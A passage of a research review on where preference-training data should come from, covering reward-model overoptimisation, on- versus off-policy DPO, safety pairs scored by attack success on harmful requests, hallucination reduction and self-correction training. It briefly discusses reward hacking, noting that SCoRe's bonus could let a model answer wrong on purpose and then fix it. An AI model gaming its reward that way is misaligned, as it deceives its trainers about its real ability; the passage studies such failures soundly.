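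Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy $\pi$ is more likely to write than the starting policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If both responses in a pair have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without using any new responses or labels.

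Much of that gain probably did not come from the weights. For long responses, the ratio can become extremely large or small, so Ackermann and colleagues raise it to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still keeps about 90% of its weight. Their method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy, which lets the model move further from its starting point. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after retraining the reward model once and 71.7% after doing so twice. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adapting a reward model to the current policy's responses throughout training, on a task where the model must decide which requests to refuse.

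Collecting new labels in every round helps more directly, but it does not eliminate overoptimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. In each round, the current policy wrote responses to 1,000 prompts, and a new reward model trained on the labelled pairs. Overoptimisation weakened with each round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. The best results came from training each reward model on the pairs from all rounds so far, so old responses remained useful, as in *Llama 2*. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

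A reward model can also be a poor match for the policy because of the model it was built from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with PPO. They had scored each reward model on a benchmark that mainly tests whether it can pick the one good response out of four. Reward models built from a matching model and trained on similar prompts all produced good policies, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The policies were much worse when the reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, including some with top scores. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Training a reward model on different prompts also hurt, but less.

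The benchmark predicted results much better when the policy stayed fixed. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from the same Tülu model, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. A reward model's mistakes may do more damage in training because the policy can move towards responses that the reward model overrates. *Llama 2* gives another possible reason for building the reward model from the chat model itself. If the two models' knowledge differs, the reward model may favour the chat model's hallucinations. Neither explanation shows why two such closely related models match so badly.

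### Another model's responses in seven languages

Recent work on multilingual models tests closeness more directly, though less cleanly than it first appears. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs of its own responses to 20,000 prompts, in English and six other European languages. The model answered each prompt 64 times, and a reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response. The rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found this better than using the lowest-scoring one. Zhang et al. then repeated the training with pairs written by the smaller aya-3B.

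EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points on a set of language tests when trained on aya-3B's responses, and it got slightly worse in several languages. When trained on its own responses, it improved in 10 of 14 cases, by up to 3.6 points. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the source of the data matters, not its quality.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. The gain of 3.6 points came from training on Italian alone. When the model trained on all seven languages together, its own responses raised its score by an average of 0.4 points and aya-3B's by 0.2. The largest gain in any language was 1.2 points with its own responses and 1.7 with aya-3B's. Aya-3B was also much weaker than EuroLLM-9B, scoring 48.4 to its 65.0 on the Danish tests, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of closeness from that of quality. The responses may also have differed in variety. For its own training,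 aya-3B generated answers at a sampling temperature of 0.1, while EuroLLM-9B used 0.7. If the team reused aya-3B's answers, they would have been more alike, leaving less contrast within each pair.

They also compared online and offline DPO on Danish. Offline training on the starting model's own responses raised the score by about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The same reward model scored the responses in both runs, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of when the responses were generated. But the online run chose from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and the team calls the result only suggestive. They think online training amplified the reward model's biases because the policy kept adapting to its scores.

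### Closing the gap offline

If online training's advantage came from having a separate reward model, offline training could use one too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using policies of up to 2.8 billion parameters and a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, starting both from the same labelled pairs. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses in each of three rounds, and a separate preference model picks the best and worst.

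The separate preference model estimated the true preferences more accurately than the DPO policy, although both started from the same network and trained on the same pairs. This may be partly because the preference model is less flexible. It converts the network's final state into a single score, while a policy's ranking depends on the probabilities of all the tokens in both responses. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise them all, but the preference model could not.

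Their offline method, DP3O, uses the preference model's estimates to soften the labels. In ordinary DPO, the gradient weight on a pair is $1-\sigma(u)$, which is always positive, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. In DP3O, the weight is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p} - \sigma(u)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that a labeller would prefer the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets how much the original label counts. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\hat{p} = 0.7$, the weight reaches zero at $u \approx 0.85$ and becomes negative beyond that. Training therefore stops widening the gap when the policy's own estimate also reaches 70%.

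| Method | Correct labels | 30% label noise | 45% label noise | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

*Average win rate against two baselines. Label noise is the probability that a label was reversed. Training times are for the runs with correct labels.*

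With correct labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. It still trailed iterative DPO by almost five points, so Zhang, Zhou and Cai overstate the result when they call the two comparable. With noisy labels, DP3O did better than iterative DPO. At 45% noise, iterative training left the policy much worse than it started, because the preference model had learned from nearly random labels and each round trained the policy further on that model's mistakes. Online training is therefore an advantage only while the reward model remains accurate enough on the responses it judges.

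The use of a separate preference model cannot explain all of Tang and colleagues' results. Such a model produced every label in their shuffled dataset, but offline training on the shuffled data still did much worse than online training on most datasets. They used only plain labels from the model, so softer labels might have helped. Part of the gap may also come from inefficient use of the labels, and the rest from how closely the responses match the current policy.

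### Separating closeness from timing

In an ordinary online run, each response is both new and likely under the current policy, so its success cannot show which property matters. A test would have to vary the two separately, for example with these four sources of training pairs:

| Source of the pairs | Likely under the current policy | Keeps pace with training |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set written by a different model | No | No |
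| A large stored pool, from which each step takes the pairs most likely under the current policy | Yes | No new responses |
| A different model that trains online in parallel, with its pairs used in order | No | Yes |
| The current policy itself | Yes | Yes |

If pairs from the stored pool worked as well as the policy's own new responses, the data would only need to resemble what the policy currently writes, and developers could reuse old data by choosing such pairs at each step. If the parallel model's pairs worked as well, the benefit would come from a gradual rise in difficulty or quality, regardless of which model wrote the responses. If the policy's own responses still did best, the likely reason would be that they contain each error in proportion to how often the policy currently makes it, so an error becomes rarer in the data as training corrects it. Choosing likely pairs from a pool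 does not guarantee these proportions.

The comparison would need the same prompts, labels from the same preference model and the same number of pairs, with results compared at equal KL divergence. The pairs would also have to match in length and in the quality gap between their two responses, because choosing by probability alone would favour short and predictable text. The test should include larger policies and a loss that fine-tunes only on good responses, since order mattered less for both. It should also measure a specific error, such as how often the model agrees with a user's wrong answer, as well as the overall win rate.

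## Whose responses work for safety and hallucination

Most of the experiments so far measured overall quality. Studies of safety and hallucination measure how often a model makes particular errors, such as helping with a harmful request or describing an object that is not in a picture. In both fields, training on the target model's own responses has often given the best results. But in one large safety comparison, the worst results also came from data that used the target's own responses as the rejected half of every pair.

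### Seven kinds of safety data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose responses come from variants of Alpaca. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and ran DPO on each set of pairs separately.

In the safety test, the trained models responded to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of responses that scored 5. The paper's example is an undisguised request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, so the rates probably reflect ordinary refusals more than resistance to elaborate jailbreaks.

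| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred, from SafeRLHF | Target's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 56.5% |
| Larger model in the same family | Target's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Target's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28.3% |
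| Human-preferred, from SafeRLHF | The other SafeRLHF response | 27% | 25% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Target's own best | Target's own worst | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14.3% |

*Attack success rate after DPO. A reward model picked the best and worst responses. Both pools include the target.*

Pairs of the target's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models, but some of the gaps were small. Qwen2-7B reached 27% with its own pairs and 30% with pairs from the pool of 11 models. With 100 prompts, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so that gap could be chance. The 40-point gap between Llama-3.1-8B's own pairs and the GPT-4o pairs is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues also found a similar pattern with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

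In the three worst datasets, every pair had the model's own response as the rejected example, so rejecting a model's own responses is not enough to make it safe. Training on the original SafeRLHF pairs, which contain nothing written by the target model, led to less than half the mean attack success rate of those three. The full results include no rate for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the mixed pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

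A cruder measure in the same results, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase, gives a different ranking. By this measure, pairs from the pool of 11 models did at least as well as the target's own pairs for every target, and far better for Mistral-7B-v0.3, where 12% of attacks succeeded compared with 68%. The paper's examples suggest that the pool taught models a standard way of refusing. After training on its own pairs, Llama-2-7B declined a request by calling it inappropriate for the platform, while the version trained on the pool began with "Sorry". GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide to harm.

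Wang and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters specifically for safety, because it hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. When they built preference pairs in the same ways from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five tests varied by at most two percentage points. But these were separate training runs, and the tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense, which a short round of DPO may barely change.

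The averages also obscure a consistent difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. All six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses to their own than when trained on pairs of their own responses. Yet the same type of GPT-4o data did badly on harmful requests.

### A shortcut in the pairs

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps of training on the GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly with the target's own pairs. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but for the target's own pairs, the scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped.

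They attribute this to the models learning style instead of safety. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the target model wrote every rejected one, the target can lower its loss by imitating GPT-4o's phrasing and layout, without learning when to refuse. Across the six models and seven datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier was moderately good at separating chosen from rejected responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate may contain too little information about safety.

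This is the same shortcut that Curci and colleagues described for fixed pairs of models. Choosing responses from a pool weakens it, because the same model can write a chosen response for one prompt and a rejected one for another. The shortcut could explain why Curci and colleagues got better results with responses from many models, while Wang and colleagues got the best results with responses from one. In both cases, results were worse when knowing which model wrote a response revealed whether it was preferred.

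Curci and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training. Policies trained on fixed pairs ranked their training pairs correctly more often than policies trained on the judged data (a difference of about 27%), but improved less on benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut from the pairs that contrast human-preferred responses with the target model's own. The attack success rate for these pairs was 51%. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses changed it to 49%, and keeping only pairs that GPT-4 rated as equally relevant to the prompt changed it to 53%. Removing leftover formatting, such as labels for speakers' turns and list symbols, raised it to 60%. None of these fixes solved the problem, and most of the differences in the rate are within the margin of error.

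The failed controls don't rule out a stylistic shortcut, because each removed one clue and left the others. Matching average length may not remove length as a clue. Curci and colleagues point out that a feature can be associated with chosen responses in one subject area and rejected responses in another. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 90% of pairs about drugs and shorter in 90% of pairs about hacking. The averages could match across the dataset, but a model that recognises the topic could still use length to identify the chosen response 90% of the time. Even so, neither paper shows that removing style differences makes a model safer.

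### Labels and earlier training

The mixed datasets were also labeled differently. A reward model ranked the target's own pairs, but in the three worst datasets, responses were labeled as chosen or rejected based only on their source. The targets had just been fine-tuned on safety data, so they probably refused many of the harmful requests. Those refusals were labeled as rejected whether or not the chosen response was safer.

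The damage would depend on how often the target model refuses and how many of the chosen responses are refusals. Suppose the target refuses 90% of harmful requests, and 70% of the chosen responses to those requests are refusals. By Pan and colleagues' formula, with Wang and colleagues' $\beta = 0.1$, training on these pairs would nearly eliminate refusals. If 95% of the chosen responses were refusals, training would instead make refusals nearly universal by the same formula. Wang and colleagues don't report either rate. They describe a version of the GPT-4o data in which a reward model ranks the two responses, but their full results don't list it separately.

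The earlier fine-tuning complicates the comparison further. It probably helped the targets write good refusals, which their own pairs depend on, and it made SafeRLHF's responses more like what the targets would write. That could be why the original SafeRLHF pairs did fairly well. But the fine-tuning also makes it less likely that the mixed pairs did badly because the chosen responses were too improbable for the target to learn. The human-preferred responses came from the same dataset the targets had trained on, yet pairing them with the target's own responses gave the highest mean attack rate.

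### Learning refusals without rejected responses

Training only on good responses removes any mismatch within a pair. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, did this with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the target harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and fine-tuned the target to give those responses without the instruction. They also trained it on its own ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

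They then swapped the training data between two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Their safety score averages three rates of harmful responses with the rate at which a model refuses harmless prompts, so lower is better. The DeepSeek model started at 50.2%. Training on its own responses lowered the score by 8.0 points, while training on Qwen's lowered it by 14.3. Qwen's refusals therefore improved the DeepSeek model's safety more than its own did.

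But the swap harmed the models' reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 22.6 points across four reasoning tests when it trained on DeepSeek's responses, but only 0.5 points when it trained on its own. At least with supervised fine-tuning, the main harm from outside responses may be to abilities unrelated to the fault.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with several others, including some that use responses from much larger teachers. Their method had the best safety score for six of seven models. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which scored 13.6% after training on 1,000 examples from a larger teacher and 19.1% after training on its own responses (lower is safer). The teacher's data again lowered reasoning scores more than the model's own responses did. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the classifier that filtered its training data also judged harmfulness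 in the tests.

Three recent papers also describe training a model on its own responses. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals the model itself produced when given a system prompt. In both cases, the rejected response was the model's ordinary one. The developers adopted the model's own refusals. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes taking both responses in each pair from the target model and using a judge to pick pairs with a large difference in score. The developers dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes sampling new responses from the model throughout training and using a copy of the model with a safety prompt to correct them token by token.

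### Three ways to build hallucination data

A model can usually decline a harmful request if something prompts it to, but it may not be able to describe a picture correctly however often it tries. For example, it might often add a dog when it describes photographs of empty parks. Outside help is therefore more important for hallucination than for safety. Yang and colleagues divide DPO methods for vision-language models into three classes by where the errors and corrections come from.

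| Class | Chosen description | Rejected description | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | A correct description | The same description with an invented bicycle | The dog, because no pair mentions it |
| Expert correction | The model's description with the dog removed by an expert | The model's original description | The dog, if the model is too unlikely to write the corrected text |
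| Pairs of the model's own responses | The response with fewer errors | The response with more errors | The dog, if both responses mention it |

Yang and colleagues report that RLAIF-V, the one method in the third class, did much better than the methods in the other two. They measured this partly with AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images, where the hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B started at 34.7%. Two methods that inject errors lowered the rate to 34.3% and 32.2%, one that uses expert corrections raised it to 35.6%, and RLAIF-V lowered it to 16.2%.

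These methods also differ in the amount of data, the judge and the number of training rounds, so their results cannot show that the source of the responses made the difference. The same results also include a counterexample, HSA-DPO, which uses expert corrections and lowered the rate of the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 from 31.8% to 13.4%.

### Making corrections easier to learn

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, outlined earlier, is called OPA-DPO (for "On-Policy Alignment"). It has four steps:

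1. The target describes a set of images. The main experiment used 4,800 examples from the RLAIF-V dataset, each with a reference answer.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the reference answer and the target's description. It scores how badly each sentence hallucinates, marks whether the error comes from misreading the image or from misunderstanding language, and rewrites the wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
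3. The target trains on the reference answers and corrected descriptions with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This makes both more likely, and the resulting model becomes the reference policy for DPO.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the reference answer and the corrected description to the original description.

The loss in the last step has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

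The correction term is the usual DPO loss, except that it weights each sentence of a corrected description by its hallucination score. The image term rewards the model for assigning a good description a higher probability with the original image than with a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked, so that the model relies on the image. Without this term, the 7-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

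The anchor term discourages DPO from making the chosen responses less likely. For each one, it adds the penalty $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho_w)$, which grows as the response's probability falls. Here $\rho_w$ is again the factor by which DPO has changed that probability.

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
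| Fine-tuning only (steps 1–3) | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO without the fine-tuning | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Full method | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

*Share of responses with at least one hallucinated object, for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and 4,800 training examples.*

DPO without the fine-tuning still reduced hallucination by 14% to 59%, even though Yang and colleagues argue that a model can never learn chosen responses it is extremely unlikely to generate. In a sample of 200 heavily corrected descriptions, DPO alone barely changed the probability of the corrected text. Much of its benefit may therefore have come from making the model's own errors less likely, which supports using those errors as rejected responses.

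The fine-tuning clearly helped too. If each stage independently removed its own share of errors, the two together would leave the smaller model with an error rate of about 15% on AMBER. The actual rate was 11.6%. For the larger model, the estimate is about 18.5%, and the actual rate was 12.8%. On Object HalBench, the combination beat the estimate for the larger model but not for the smaller one. Fine-tuning on the corrections therefore seems to make DPO more effective, though less consistently than the theory suggests. The full method also involved longer training than either stage alone.

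The smaller model improved partly by mentioning fewer objects. It mentioned 47.9% of the objects in AMBER's images, down from 51.6%. It also answered "yes" less often when asked whether an object was present, and its accuracy on a difficult set of these questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

### Outside hints in the model's own words

In a newer method, the target model writes both responses in each training pair. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, had the target, LLaVA-1.5-7B, describe each image eight times, and an image generator drew a new picture from each description. A larger vision-language model compared the new pictures with the original and listed the objects that recurred. The target then described the original image eight more times with this list as a hint, and the larger model picked the best and worst descriptions.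 Nam and Jeong then used DPO to train the target on these pairs without the hint.

With 7,000 pairs, this method lowered the smaller model's AMBER rate from 36.8% to 9.6%. In the same tests, OPA-DPO reached 13.7% and RLAIF-V 15.8%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the new method was only slightly better than OPA-DPO, at 9.2% versus 9.4%.

Nam and Jeong also repeated the experiment with other models writing both descriptions in each pair. The images, hints and judge stayed the same.

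| Who wrote both descriptions | AMBER | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18.5% | 21.6% |
| The target, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.6% | 4.0% |

*Share of responses with at least one hallucinated object.*

Training on pairs written entirely by another model reduced the target model's hallucinations by 30% to 58%, while training on the target's own pairs reduced them by 74% to 92%. One model wrote both descriptions in every pair, so a difference in style between two writers cannot explain the gap. This is the clearest evidence here that pairs work less well simply because another model wrote them.

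This comparison still does not fully separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of model quality, because all three outside models were newer and probably much better at describing images than the target. Even the worst of their eight descriptions may have contained few hallucinations, leaving the target little to learn from. Separating the two effects would require an outside model that hallucinates about as often as the target and makes similar mistakes, and none was tested.

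### Separating authorship from mismatch

OPA-DPO and the worst safety datasets both use an outside model's text as the chosen response and the target's own as the rejected one, but OPA-DPO worked well and those datasets worked badly. In OPA-DPO, GPT-4V edits the target's description as little as possible, so the corrected text keeps most of the original style and differs mainly where the error was. In the safety data, GPT-4o wrote its responses from scratch, and nobody checked that they were safer than the target's. OPA-DPO also makes the chosen text familiar to the target before DPO begins. Any of these differences could matter, as could the difference between learning to refuse and learning to describe.

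The closest existing test, in *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025), measured chat quality. It used UltraFeedback prompts and varied both the source of the responses and the method of labeling the pairs.

| Who wrote the pair | Who chose the better response | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The target | Reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
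| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral | Always Gemma | 13.3% | 10.3% |

*Win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.*

Whose responses worked best depended on the model being trained. Llama-2 gained far more from its own pairs than from any others, but the small Llama 3.2 model did slightly better with Gemma's. The last two rows use the same responses with different labels. In one, the reward model chose the better response, and it picked Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's was always chosen, which cut the Llama 3.2 model's win rate in half and left it worse than before training.

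That result supports the concern about Wang and colleagues' mixed pairs, but it has two possible causes, which Huang and Goyal didn't separate. Always preferring Gemma makes some labels wrong, and it also means that Gemma's style identifies the preferred response in every pair. Huang and Goyal found consistent stylistic differences between the two models, such as more emojis in Gemma's responses, and the trained model picked these up. The single-model pairs also had an advantage, because the reward model picked the best and worst of five responses, whereas the mixed pairs had only one response from each model.

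An experiment on safety could separate these effects with four datasets. The target would write both responses in the first, and an outside model of similar ability would write both in the second. The third and fourth would pair a response from each model. The outside model's response would always be the chosen one in the third, and it would be chosen in half of the pairs within every subject area in the fourth. Each model would write several responses per prompt, and one reward model would label all four datasets so that the chosen response was always the safer one. The datasets would also need similar gaps in safety between chosen and rejected responses, and similar shares of refusals in each group.

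Comparing the first two datasets would show the effect of outside authorship alone. Comparing the two mixed datasets would show the effect of a writer's style giving away the label, since both would contain equal amounts of text from the same two models. The experiment should measure the attack success rate before training and use many more than 100 test prompts. Researchers could test hallucination the same way by replacing refusals with correct descriptions. If the balanced mixture worked about as well as the target's own pairs, developers could keep using other models' responses, as long as each model's text appeared equally often on both sides of the pairs.

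## Correcting and admitting errors: one's own and others'

Preference training tries to stop a model from giving bad responses at all. Developers can also train a model to fix a response, or to admit that it was wrong. The error is then part of the text that the model reads before it responds, so it may matter a great deal whose error it is. Some of the most direct evidence on whether a model has to train on its own errors comes from experiments on correction, which suggest that it does, and an experiment on confession, which suggests that it doesn't.

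### Stored mistakes and new ones

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave models two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to fix any it found, without saying whether the answer was right. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems from MATH on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second, because it changed many more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

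The team first tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own text. In a method called STaR, they kept the cases where the model had corrected itself, trained on those, and repeated the process three times. In Pair-SFT, they matched wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem and trained the model to write the right one after the wrong one. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes.

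| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
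| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

*Accuracy on MATH. The last two columns give shares of all problems.*

To find out why Pair-SFT gained so little, Kumar and colleagues tracked how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts during training. It got better at correcting attempts stored before training began, even on problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting attempts it had just written.

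The stored attempts came from the same model before fine-tuning. They were on-policy data by the looser definition, which includes anything the reference policy is likely to produce. The experiment therefore shows that a model's own past errors can go out of date, much as the early responses did in Tang and colleagues' offline runs. It provides only indirect evidence about other models' errors.

Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly on code. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro with Pair-SFT and had it repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Its success rate rose from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to the 60.6% achieved with reinforcement learning. But this skill did not carry over to its own programs. When it revised those on another benchmark, HumanEval, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts, whereas the untrained model's had risen by 3.0. HumanEval has only 164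 problems, though, so the two results differ by about eight problems.

### Rewarding the second attempt

New attempts keep the errors up to date, but they do not prevent a second problem, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. A model can earn full reward by giving its best answer on the first attempt and repeating it on the second. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, the model soon stopped changing its answers.

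Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty holds the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The model can then earn more only by improving on its usual first answers. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out the KL penalties, is

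$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the reward is 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 2 for giving the right answer twice, 0 for failing twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model could exploit this by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then fixing it. That does not seem to have happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus.

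SCoRe improved the change in accuracy from first to second attempt by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. People often quote this figure for the method, but it is not the gain in accuracy. Second-attempt accuracy rose by 23.0 points, partly because first attempts also improved. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The untrained model corrected 23 of the 500 problems and made 79 right answers wrong, while the SCoRe model corrected 29 and made 7 right answers wrong.

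Pair-SFT fixed 27 problems, nearly as many as SCoRe. As a share of wrong first answers, the untrained model fixed about 10%, Pair-SFT 11% and SCoRe 14.5%. So training on new attempts did help the model fix its own mistakes, but it mainly learned when not to change an answer. A version trained with reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8% on its first try, so self-correction added 2.6 points to what the model could achieve by answering once.

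Each part of SCoRe contributed to the gain between attempts, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, to 2.6 without the bonus, and to 2.2 when STaR replaced reinforcement learning in the second stage. In some runs, the team mixed first attempts sampled from the original model with new attempts, and they report that this can help substantially when training data are limited.

### Artificial errors that match the real ones

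If stored errors go out of date, developers might write artificial ones that cover everything the model is likely to get wrong. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using four-digit multiplication, small Sudoku puzzles and three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the correct solutions, and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training loss excluded the wrong steps, so the models learned to react to errors without learning to make them.

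The artificial errors closely resembled the natural ones. For multiplication, the team collected 100 natural errors per model and drew 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each solution. At least 95% of the natural errors matched an artificial error digit for digit.

The trained models handled artificial errors well but often missed natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83% of artificial errors and 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of artificial errors and 8% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 did best on multiplication, where it noticed 78% of natural errors, but it fixed only 40% of them, compared with 99% of artificial ones. Overall accuracy barely changed on multiplication and rose by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

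The same wrong digits can be easier for a model to detect when they are inserted artificially than when the model produces them itself. Artificial errors are inserted at random steps, usually ones the model would have got right. If the model predicts 56 but the text contains 54, the mismatch is evidence of an error. When the error is the model's own, 54 is what it predicts, so there is no mismatch to detect. This would explain why Wu and colleagues' models often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

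This is a problem for the idea that outside data only need to include the right kinds of error, because the data in this experiment included the exact errors and that was not enough. But Wu and colleagues measured this overlap only for multiplication, and the sharpest drop was on Sudoku. The natural errors also came from a sister model trained only on correct solutions. Most importantly, the team never trained a model on its own natural errors, so the experiment shows that one substitute for them fails, but not that training on them would work.

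### The self-correction blind spot

A model might fail to fix an error because it cannot, or because it does not try. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the wrong answer appears in the user's message and the model writes a reply. In the other, the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own response, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. The self-correction blind spot is

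$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's response})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 65.2% of errors in grade-school mathematics problems when the user seemed to have made them, but from only 1.9% when they appeared in its own response. This relative drop of 97% is its blind spot on those problems. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across three sets of problems and 14 models that do not write out long reasoning.

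Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's response, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

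*Share of problems with a right final answer, averaged over 14 models.*

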